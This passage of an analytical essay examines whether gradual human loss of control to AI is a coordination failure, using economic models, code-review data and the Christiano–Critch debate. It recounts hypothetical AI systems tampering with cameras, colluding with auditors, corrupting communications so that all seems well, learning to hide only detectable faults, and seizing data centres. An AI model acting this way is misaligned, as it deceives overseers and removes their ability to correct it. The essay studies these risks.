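Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story were far from fully aligned. Critch told him that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it requires being good at both cooperation and alignment. Critch had also written in the original post that giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure were complementary, and arguably both necessary. He did not go as far as saying that the catastrophe would be *only* a coordination failure.

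In his other reply, he supposes two rival cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business than about those values, and its AI systems do what its members want. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, until A begins to dominate or threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, so B allows a similar one to develop at home. The power-seekers in this scenario are people, so it is compatible with the assumption that no AI seeks power.

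Christiano asked why the subculture would win. People who care about human flourishing can also build efficient firms and invest to have more influence later. He could think of several advantages that the subculture might have:

- It might be willing to use misaligned AI, or have goals that are easier to build into AI. In either case the cause would still be an alignment problem.
- It might save more of its income.
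- It might coordinate better because its members share the same values, an idea that he credited to Wei Dai.

Critch thought Dai's idea was close to what he meant. He added that people in B who wanted more influence would often find it easiest to invest in the subculture or copy it, which would help it spread. Christiano replied that this doesn't explain how the subculture got ahead in the first place. He also doubted that production-minded firms would cooperate across blocs. An American manufacturer that gave its Chinese competitors its best ideas for free would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would select against that kind of cooperation. The exchange ended with Critch answering that highly automated companies would be better at striking deals that benefited both sides, and that the parts of a company most successful at this might also be the parts least aligned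 with people.

I think Christiano asked the right question, and Critch never fully answered it. Critch's argument requires an advantage that comes from neglecting human values, is large enough to matter, and doesn't depend on badly aligned AI.

### How strong is the pressure?

The advantage from saving is the easiest of these to calculate. Christiano gave an example in which the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%. He said that person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

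Suppose that everyone earns the same return, r, on what they own. Someone who reinvests a fraction σ of their income then grows richer at the rate σr, while the economy grows at 0.99r. When the economy has grown by a factor G, this person's wealth has grown by a factor G^(σ/0.99), so

share remaining = G^(σ/0.99 − 1).

With σ = 0.95 and G = 10,000, this gives 10,000^(−0.0404), or about 0.69, so the loss is closer to a third than a half. To lose half, the person would have to save only about 91.5%, or the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold. Christiano overestimated the loss, and the smaller figure helps his argument.

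| Savings rate | Share remaining after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in the saver's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

The pressure is weak for people who save nearly as much as their rivals and very strong for people who don't. Christiano put the global savings rate at only 25%. At that rate people would still become ten times richer, but they would own almost none of the world and might find it hard to influence how the other owners used the rest.

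He expected people to need only a small part of their resources for a rapidly rising quality of life. This is probably true once they are much richer, but less so at the start. Suppose people begin by consuming 75% of their income, keep their consumption at that level, and reinvest the rest, while their rivals save 99% from the first day. People's share falls to about a third by the time the economy has grown tenfold, then levels off at a little over a quarter, where it remains after 10,000-fold growth. Almost all of the loss comes early, when people still need most of their income to live on. This fits Critch's reply, in which he agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny and said that the advantage of ignoring human values comes early on.

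The calculation leaves out taxes. Taxing away about 4% of the income of those saving 99% would cancel their advantage over those saving 95%, and Christiano thought taxes usually transfer far more than that from high savers to low savers. Countries might compete by cutting such taxes, but he expected this to work even more slowly. The calculation also leaves out war. He thought the most obvious ways for this kind of competition to do harm were war between high-saving and low-saving blocs and races to grab resources where property rights are insecure. A bloc that loses a war could lose as much in a year as it would lose through differences in saving over several centuries of ordinary growth.

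But the most important thing the calculation leaves out for the boards is speed, because it assumes that everyone earns the same return. Suppose two companies save equally, but one stops for a two-day review each time its rival doubles in size. The delay hardly matters if the rival doubles every year, since the company takes 367 days to do what the rival does in 365. But if the rival doubles every week, the company takes nine days to do what the rival does in seven.

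| Time for rivals to double in size | Share kept by the company that stops for reviews, after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| One year | 95% |
| One month | 56% |
| One week | 13% |

This probably exaggerates the cost, since a company needn't stop all its work during a review, and it leaves out any costly mistakes reviews catch. Still, it shows why a check that is cheap today might become expensive even if it takes no longer. So whether Critch is right about the pressure depends partly on how fast AI makes the economy grow.

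Whether competition removes a human check also depends on how long an adequate review takes. One commenter suggested that this was the real crux of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano. He read Critch as imagining reviews that a small team could always do in a few days but that become uncompetitive anyway. He guessed that Christiano imagines reviews that get much harder as systems become more capable, until they take a large part of the effort that went into training the system. If reviews do get that hard, better alignment methods could shorten them and weaken the pressure to drop them.

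Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He offered these as betting odds in the discussion and did not derive them from a model.

### Models of firms in an automation race

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formally models firms that harm themselves by automating too much. The AI systems in the model work correctly, and every firm can see the consequences of its own and its rivals' actions. The firms are harmed because the workers they lay off are also customers.

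An industry has N identical firms, and each decides what fraction of its jobs to automate. In one illustration, there are seven firms, a worker costs 1, and AI does the same job for 0.30, so a firm saves 0.70 on each job it automates. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the job loses only 0.05.

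Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so in the illustration the extra cost of automating one more job equals the fraction of jobs the firm has already automated. A firm acting alone automates until this cost reaches 0.70 − 0.05, or 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at 0.70 − 0.35, or 35%. In general, the gap between these two fractions is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where N is the number of firms, ℓ is the loss of sales for each automated job and k measures how quickly automation becomes harder.

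| | Jobs automated | Each firm's gain in profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Workers' income, as a share of its original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven firms deciding separately | 65% | 1.6% | 54.5% |
| Seven firms deciding together | 35% | 6.1% | 75.5% |

The owners forgo about three-quarters of what they could have gained from automation, and the workers lose more. Firms that know this still automate 65%, because that is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. The gap disappears with one owner and widens as the number of firms grows.

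Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer not to call the problem a coordination failure, because communication alone can't solve it. It clearly is one in the broader sense that covers prisoner's dilemmas. They find that an agreement among some of the firms would narrow the gap without closing it. If four of the seven acted together, those four would still automate 50%. They also doubt that an agreement among all seven would hold, because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and automation is expensive to undo. A tax on each automated job would work, at a rate of 0.30 in this example. Neither taxes on profits nor a basic income would change how much firms automate.

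In an extension of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model that is directly relevant to Critch's story, AI also produces more per job than a person does. This gives each firm another reason to automate, because it can take a larger share of the industry's sales. When every firm automates, these gains cancel out, so better AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. But the model measures money, and they caution that people may still be better off overall because goods become cheaper.

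The results depend heavily on how much income the displaced workers recover. If they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past episodes make this unlikely. They introduce the model with recent layoffs, such as Block's decision in February 2026 to cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. These layoffs don't test the theory, because layoffs would also happen if firms were automating the right amount.

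Even if the model is right, it settles only part of the dispute. It supports Critch by showing that well-informed firms using perfectly obedient AI can race into an outcome they all regret. But the firms in the model never lose control of their systems. The proceeds still reach the shareholders, as Christiano said they would, though there is less to distribute. A government that can still levy a tax can fix the problem.

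*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) comes closer to the board's reviews, although it models individual users of AI. They can check the AI's work thoroughly, accept it by default, or do something in between. Over time they adjust according to how much they trust the system, which errors they notice, and how tiresome the checking is. Those who care mostly about getting a lot done tend to settle into accepting whatever the system produces. They trust its fluency, so they discover hidden errors late or never.

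Hila argues that when many people do this without shared norms, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each person saves effort and everyone's standards of evidence decline. He thinks better communication and institutional rules could reduce the problem. His model is a theoretical sketch with no data, so we can't learn from it how common the habit is.

If boards behave at all like these users, competition explains only part of what happens to the reviews. A board that reviews less also finds fewer mistakes, and may conclude that the system needs less reviewing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a related result by Bastani and Cachon (2025), who found that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it properly. Neither effect depends on competition, so a single owner of every company could also let reviews lapse, though more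 slowly than boards under competitive pressure. An agreement between companies wouldn't bring the reviews back unless it required them.

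## How control can be kept in name and lost in fact

A board that waives its reviews keeps the right to bring them back, but it may no longer know enough to use that right well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), studies this problem in ordinary companies. Its terms "formal authority" and "real authority" correspond to formal and effective control. In its examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

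### A principal who approves what she hasn't checked

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal, such as a board, holds the right to decide, and an agent, such as a manager, makes proposals. They can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that nobody would want to pick a project blindly.

The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E. She then picks the best one for her, which is worth B. Otherwise she has to rely on the agent, who finds out with probability e and proposes the project that suits him best. On average this project is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent's choice serves her. Since αB is better than nothing, she approves it. If neither of them finds out anything, no project goes ahead. Leaving out the cost of investigating,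 her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The agent gets his way whenever he knows what the projects are worth and the principal doesn't, so his real authority is (1 − E)·e. The table uses invented numbers, with B = 1.

| Situation | E | e | α | Her payoff | Agent's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks most proposals | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| She checks few, and the agent serves her badly | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
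| She checks few, and the agent serves her well | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A principal who goes from checking most proposals to checking few, while α falls to 0.1, loses about 85% of her payoff. She keeps all her rights, including the right to refuse any proposal, but refusing everything she hadn't checked would give her only 0.05, compared with 0.14 if she approves it. So she sensibly goes on approving proposals she knows nothing about.

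The agent doesn't have to want anything for itself. In the original model, the agent is a person who likes perks, career opportunities or an easier job, but the principal's payoff depends only on how often the agent has a proposal and how well the proposal serves her. An AI system that proposes whatever scores highest on some measure can therefore take the agent's place, even if it has no interest in being obeyed and stops as soon as she refuses. Proxy drift then appears in the model as a fall in α.

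If α is negative, approving unchecked proposals is worse than doing nothing. With α = −0.5 and the other numbers as in the rows where she checks few proposals, approving the unchecked ones gives her −0.42 and refusing them gives her 0.05. Aghion and Tirole mostly set this case aside, because a principal who knew that α was negative would refuse everything she hadn't checked. The harm can last only if she doesn't know that α is negative, learns it too late, or would lose too much by refusing. A company might lose too much by refusing if its rivals all keep approving.

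Ignorance of α would also explain why she checks so little. In the model she chooses how hard to investigate, and her gain from a slightly better chance of finding out is proportional to 1 − αe. This factor is 0.19 when she checks most proposals and 0.90 when she checks few and the agent serves her badly. She then has almost five times as much to gain from looking, yet she looks one-sixteenth as often. Either investigating has become much harder, or she is wrong about α. If she believes that α is still 0.9, she thinks the factor is only 0.11.

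### How the agent's authority grows

Aghion and Tirole discuss several things that increase an agent's real authority while the principal keeps every right. Overload is the simplest. Suppose a manager can examine eight proposals a week. If ten arrive, E, the share she can examine, is 0.8. If a faster system sends her 160, E is 0.05, although she works as hard as before.

Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the principal can only start investigating once the agent has proposed a product, and the product earns money only until something better replaces it, so each day she spends investigating is a day of lost sales. Suppose she begins with a 10% chance per day of finding out what the product is worth. Ignoring interest, she does best to approve it immediately if it will last less than 10·α/(1 − α) days, which is 90 days if α is 0.9 and about one day if α is 0.1. If α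 is 0.1 but she believes it is 0.9, she will approve every product that lasts less than 90 days without investigating, when she should investigate almost all of them. If AI speeds up the economy and products become obsolete sooner, she will approve more of them without investigating.

Good performance figures have the same effect. When the principal can measure profit and pay the agent according to it, she has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office set budgets and bonuses for its established businesses and mostly left them alone, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where such incentives were harder to design. This is reasonable as long as the figures measure what the principal wants. Under proxy drift they would no longer do so, but she would still stop investigating because the figures were excellent.

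Shared ownership can weaken or strengthen oversight. If a company has 20 equal owners, each does all the work of her own investigation but gets only a twentieth of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. But more owners can also check more proposals. If each owner could check 5% of the proposals without effort and could not check more, 20 owners checking independently would cover about 64%. Free-riding therefore matters most when checking takes real effort.

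Under the single-owner test, only some of this lost control counts as a coordination failure. If one person owned the company, free-riding would disappear. If she also owned all its rivals, most of the urgency would disappear too, since nobody could overtake her while she investigated. She could still be overloaded, though she could slow the system down without falling behind a competitor. Misleading figures would fool her as much as they would fool 20 separate owners, and perhaps more, because she would have no rival's figures to compare them with.

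### Three tests of effective control

Effective control takes knowledge as well as the power to change what happens. In practice people often learn what they chose only afterwards, so it also matters whether they can reverse it. This gives three tests for anyone who holds a right to decide:

- Does she know what she is choosing?
- Would a different choice change the outcome?
- Can she undo the choice?

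Christiano's misled investors lack the knowledge that control requires. A mayor can have that knowledge and still lack control if her choice makes no difference. If she is free to choose between two policing systems that both learned to minimise reported crime, she may understand both perfectly, but either way she will get fewer reports and perhaps no less crime.

The test of undoing covers the cost of reversing a decision as well as whether reversal is possible. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who acts without prior approval, while the principal evaluates the project later and can reverse it at a cost. Suppose reversing a project costs her 5, and switching to the right one would gain her 2 in a minor matter and 10 in a major one. She will tolerate the minor mistakes and correct the major ones. If the cost rises to 12, perhaps because other systems now depend on the project, she will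 correct neither, although she still has the right to.

We also need to specify whose control we are testing. If one of the 20 firms keeps its review of its AI, the other 19 will still damage the industry by dropping theirs. That firm knows what it is choosing, and its choice affects its own profits. It can't prevent the damage alone, but all 20 firms together could. This is a collective action problem, in which no party can change the outcome alone but the group can. If the group can't change it either, because nobody knows what they are choosing or because every available option leads to the same outcome, an agreement wouldn't help.

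### Passive loss of control

AI risk researchers often call this passive loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, defines it in a way that closely matches the model. Under its definition, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". Opacity and complexity lower E by making investigation harder, and speed lowers it through overload and urgency. The word "incentivise" also covers a principal who could investigate but has no good reason to. The supposition that no AI seeks power rules out active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control.

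The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on active loss of control, which lists abilities that AI systems would need to escape control, such as deceiving people and evading oversight. A footnote defines passive loss of control as the undermining of human control through over-reliance on AI, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy. Passive loss of control requires none of the listed abilities, so evidence that AI systems lack them would not show that it is unlikely.

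Other recent publications cover both active and passive loss of control but weigh them differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, including gradual changes in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on systems that seek power, on the grounds that a system that actively resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. This is a good reason to worry more about active loss of control, other things being equal, but a system that doesn't resist correction can be just as hard to recover from if nobody knows it needs correcting.

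People debating autonomous weapons have long used "meaningful human control" for a similar requirement, which is roughly that whoever approves a strike should understand it well enough, and have enough time, to refuse it. The European Union's AI Act has a weaker, related rule that requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the law doesn't specify very well how much understanding is enough. They hold that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless.

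Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. They require four things of anyone in control:

- She can set goals and change them.
- She has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening.
- She has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
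- The parts of her organisation have goals that fit together well enough.

The clause about foregone conclusions is equivalent to the test of making a difference, since people don't control an outcome that would have happened anyway. Sensing can fail through distorted or lagging indicators, which is how proxy drift would make it fail. Chin and colleagues conclude that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that this has been possible for a long time.

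### Delegating to a faithful agent

The same definition also supports the more optimistic view that delegating to a competent and faithful agent gives people more effective control. If control means reliably getting what one has decided to pursue, a patient who can't operate on herself gains control over her health by choosing a good surgeon. Chin and colleagues allow that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also point out that control exists at different levels, so someone who loses control over details may keep it over the larger matter.

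Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, take a similar view of individuals. They don't count it as a loss of power when someone who uses GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. She has lost a skill, but she can still see her situation accurately and go where she wants.

In the table above, the principal who checks few proposals and has an agent that serves her well gets 0.98, slightly more than the principal who checks most of them. Her agent's real authority is 0.94, the same as when the agent serves her badly. So we can't tell from real authority alone whether anything has gone wrong, because that depends on α.

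Aghion and Tirole even find that a principal can benefit from knowing less. A manager who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a boss who knows less may gain more from his extra effort than she loses in control. For this reason, the best-run firm in their model always leaves its principal somewhat overloaded. This effect probably doesn't carry over to AI, since a machine is unlikely to work less hard because people sometimes reject its proposals. But the main advantage of delegating would remain, because the agent can investigate far more projects than the principal can.

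The main question is how she could know that α is high. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the agent's favourite project is also hers. If she examines eight randomly chosen proposals a week and α is 0.1, about seven of them will be wrong for her. She would find out within a week and stop approving the rest. So she shouldn't go on for long checking few proposals while the agent serves her badly, even though E is only 0.05.

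This is a serious objection to the pessimistic story, but it assumes that the principal recognises a bad proposal when she examines one. In the model, a principal who investigates successfully learns exactly what the projects are worth. But a police commissioner who investigates by reading crime statistics learns how well a proposal scores on the proxy, and the system chose it because it scores well. She could examine every proposal and still approve them all. She would have the same problem with Christiano's videos, which look acceptable to everyone who watches them.

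A slow decline is also harder to catch than a sudden one. If α slips from 0.99 to 0.95, a principal who examines 50 proposals has about an 8% chance of finding nothing wrong, and if she finds one or two bad ones, she may attribute them to chance. She also sees less reason to keep checking an agent the better it has performed, because the gain from checking, 1 − αe, approaches zero as e and α approach 1.

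Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to preserve some independent knowledge inside AI laboratories. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or software, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to pause releases that depend on it. The auditors would sample the work, much as the principal samples proposals, so the audits should take modest effort. They would test whether people understand the work. People need that understanding to notice that the work serves the wrong end, but they could have it and still not notice. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratories racing one another might gradually weaken the audits.

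### People reviewing code written by AI

The best measurements of what happens to human checks come from software, where AI already does much of the work and companies keep detailed records. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within 12 months. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

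| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without commenting | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

When the company reached its target after ten months, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. We estimate that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they were doing more careful reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

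This looks more like the overloaded manager, who works as hard as ever while E falls, than like excessive trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, people were no less likely to review the AI-authored ones. People also took about 20% longer to get from first reviewing an AI-authored pull request to merging it. The target, the number of merged pull requests, was itself a proxy. It rose as intended without showing that people were checking less of the work.

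These figures don't show that the company lost effective control. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, and reviewers already approved about half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote most of them. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures can miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and had no limits on its AI budget, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

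The company also made some of these changes deliberately. Late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it was delegating formal as well as real authority, though it could presumably take this back.

Bodkin and colleagues studied a much broader set of organisations, though only their public code. Across 224 organisations with prominent AI projects, they compared pull requests from early 2024, before AI agents commonly wrote code, with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, the rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell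 below 30%, or to about 40% among repositories that were active throughout.

By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Regular contributors were typically submitting almost three times as much code. The comment and code figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but together they suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, spread over much more code.

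Bodkin and colleagues treat comments as a rough sign of attention and say that a decline in comments does not prove poor understanding. Their method detects only some AI use, so some of the pull requests without signs of it were probably AI-written. People may also work differently in public projects than they do inside companies.

There is some evidence that when people do review AI-written code, they review it more closely than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, so the pattern may depend on the setting.

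Closer review may not help if the reviewer learns about the code from another AI system. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 79% had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But 89% said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid, and only 13–23% had AI write review comments autonomously. These self-reports don't measure how often a developer who relied on an AI summary missed something she would have caught by reading the code.

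The AI laboratories are probably further along. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reported that its model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all three without understanding the result.

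The 75% figure is weak evidence about control. It comes from companies that sell AI coding tools, and it counts code, the measure that failed IBM. An engineer who designs a program, has AI write it and reads every line has more control than one who types a tenth of the code and never looks at the rest. Remarks by staff are better evidence of how well people understand the work, though they are only anecdotes. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that AI models drive. An employee at Anthropic described days when everything breaks and they realise that they no longer know what they have been doing.

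### Skill, trust and approval

People may also lose the skill to check a machine, or trust it so much that they accept its output even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a law firm's blog, mentions a study in which doctors' rate of detecting tumours was 6% lower after several months of performing colonoscopies with AI assistance. If the decline reflects lost skill, it matters mainly when the doctor has to catch the system's mistakes or work without it. Patients could still be better off overall if the doctor and the system together found more tumours than the doctor once found alone.

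Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. AI use impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't save them significant time. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the company's records because AI use was assigned at random, but the programmers were learning something new, so the results may not apply to experts reviewing familiar work. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked a machine's output more and showed less automation bias. If so, an organisation can reduce the problem without any agreement with its rivals.

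The evidence about ordinary users comes from Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service in one week of December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to disempower the user, meaning to lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

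Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Only a few conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written for them. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

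This is weak evidence about the kind of catastrophe that Christiano describes. Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time, so they couldn't observe what happens when someone relies on AI for years, and they didn't study boards, ministries or companies. They also regard deference as disempowering only when it leads someone to act on false beliefs or against her own values, which is close to saying that whether deference disempowers depends on α.

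But one of their findings is close to proxy drift. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower received more approval than average. A model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. A company that trains its AI on approval could therefore push it towards conversations that users like now and regret later. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why the pattern exists, but suggest it might partly reflect a real desire to defer. Companies that train AI on approval compete for users, so an agreement between them might help. But the users are not competing with anyone in these conversations, and they rate the advice highly even though they are free to ignore it.

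## When people act together and still get it wrong

Users can rate bad advice highly without any rival pushing them to do it, and a united humanity could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. The misinformed owner of 20 firms, who failed the single-owner test through error alone, is hypothetical. Anyone who thinks proxy drift doesn't reduce to coordination has to explain how all of humanity could end up in her position.

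### Results that look fine to everyone

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains this by pointing to videos that people would still rate as acceptable after things had gone badly wrong. He expected systems trained on such ratings to actually avoid killing people, so asking whether the robots were killing anyone wouldn't reveal a problem that lay in facts humans couldn't understand.

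Carl Shulman objected that such a system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano had himself written that controlling what the sensors pick up is easier than making the world good. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a camera leave hints along the way, which a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

The assumption that no AI seeks power rules out tampering with cameras, since that is a forbidden way to raise a score. The videos must therefore be genuine, but they can still mislead. A city might have little crime and contented residents while getting its news from a system that learned which stories keep them contented. Someone could watch every hour of footage from this city and find nothing to object to.

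Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which is mainly about AI that does seek power, explains why people would come to depend on evidence of this kind. The less they understand a domain, the more they have to let the AI system act and judge it by the results. AI systems would also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano doesn't consider not understanding a domain bad in itself, since he doesn't know how an Amazon warehouse works either. But someone at Amazon presumably does, and in the world he describes there may be nobody who understands how things work.

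Corrections may help less than we hope. Christiano points out that a system penalised for bad behaviour could learn to behave well, or could learn to avoid only the bad behaviour that people are likely to detect. He thinks it is unclear which one training would produce. The second doesn't require scheming, because when people repeatedly remove the faults they can see, the remaining faults will tend to be ones they can't.

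In the later catastrophe story that Shah compared with Critch's, Christiano imagines a society that handles AI more competently than he expects. In early accidents, an investment adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let a city fall while corrupting its communications so that all seems well. People respond sensibly by penalising frauds that come to light later, auditing the auditors and installing many more sensors. Governments also sign treaties. People can tell that the treaties roughly work because nobody is dying, but they can't tell what the treaties do.

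Eventually people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Some automated auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms people understand. An auditor that gives the same answer regardless of the facts provides no information, so consulting more of them doesn't help. People want better sensors, but they can only use the measures they already have to train machines to build them.

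The story is an imperfect example of united failure. It ends with machines seizing data centres and killing people who try to intervene, which the supposition of no power-seeking AI rules out. Partway through, people still understand enough to shut everything down, but no country will do it alone for fear of becoming militarily irrelevant, which is a coordination failure. Even so, the treaties don't solve the problem of bad evidence, and a single world government would have had the same sensors.

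### How long would a united humanity take to notice?

Suppose a world government receives one report a year on whether its AI systems still serve people. It initially thinks there is a 5% chance that they don't. Each report has a 1% chance of being alarming if the systems still serve people and a 10% chance if they have drifted. Pausing the systems would do 10 units of harm and the catastrophe would do 100, so the government pauses if it thinks the chance of drift is above 10%. These numbers are invented to help show what the disagreement depends on.

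If the first report is alarming, the government raises its estimate from 5% to about 34% and pauses. But if the systems have drifted, there is a 90% chance that the first report is reassuring. What happens next depends on whether the reports fail independently.

| Years of reports | Chance of at least one alarming report if each fails independently | Chance if all share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
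| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

Even poor evidence will probably reveal the drift within a decade if the reports are independent, but if they share a blind spot, another 40 years of reports will add nothing. Likewise, fifty inspectors may find what one would miss if they examine different parts of the economy, but probably not if they all watch the same video.

A run of good reports can also leave a government too reassured to act on a bad one. After 17 good reports, a government that treats them as independent puts the chance of drift at only about 1%. One alarming report then raises its estimate to 9.4%, which isn't enough to make it pause. It carries on even though it is united and reasons correctly from what it believes about the reports.

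Disunity might even help here, because a rival that measures different things may expose an error that a single authority would miss. This advantage would shrink if the rivals all bought their AI systems from the same few companies, because their figures would then tend to have the same errors.

### Unity as a stopgap

Shulman and Christiano also discussed whether a united humanity could fight back. Shulman thought *What failure looks like* misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies, and cited a Vox article that had summarised Part I as human irrelevance rather than extinction. He thought AI systems that went wrong would end up controlling military force, and that humanity could not then recover "even if unified".

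Christiano replied that failure would presumably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than a clean war. But he worried that emphasising this "makes unity and stability seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". He thought emphasising robot armies had a similar drawback, since people would be in trouble with or without a literal army. Shulman agreed that AI systems could act earlier against a divided humanity, but wanted readers to understand that the AI would end up controlling the means of coercion either way.

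This exchange was largely about Part II, where AI systems seek influence. If the systems are hostile, unity only helps temporarily, because they eventually become strong enough to win. Christiano said that robot armies were not a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals, so we can't assume the remark applies to a world where no AI seeks power.

I think the claim that unity is only a stopgap survives in a weaker form. A united humanity has no rival to overtake it, so it can pause its AI systems for as long as it likes. The pause gives people time but does not improve the reports they get. How far the claim holds depends on what people can find out during the pause. If careful study of the paused systems would reveal the drift, unity comes close to solving the problem. If the facts are beyond human comprehension, people would have to choose between stopping for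 good and starting again without knowing whether it is safe.

### A war that nobody knowingly risked

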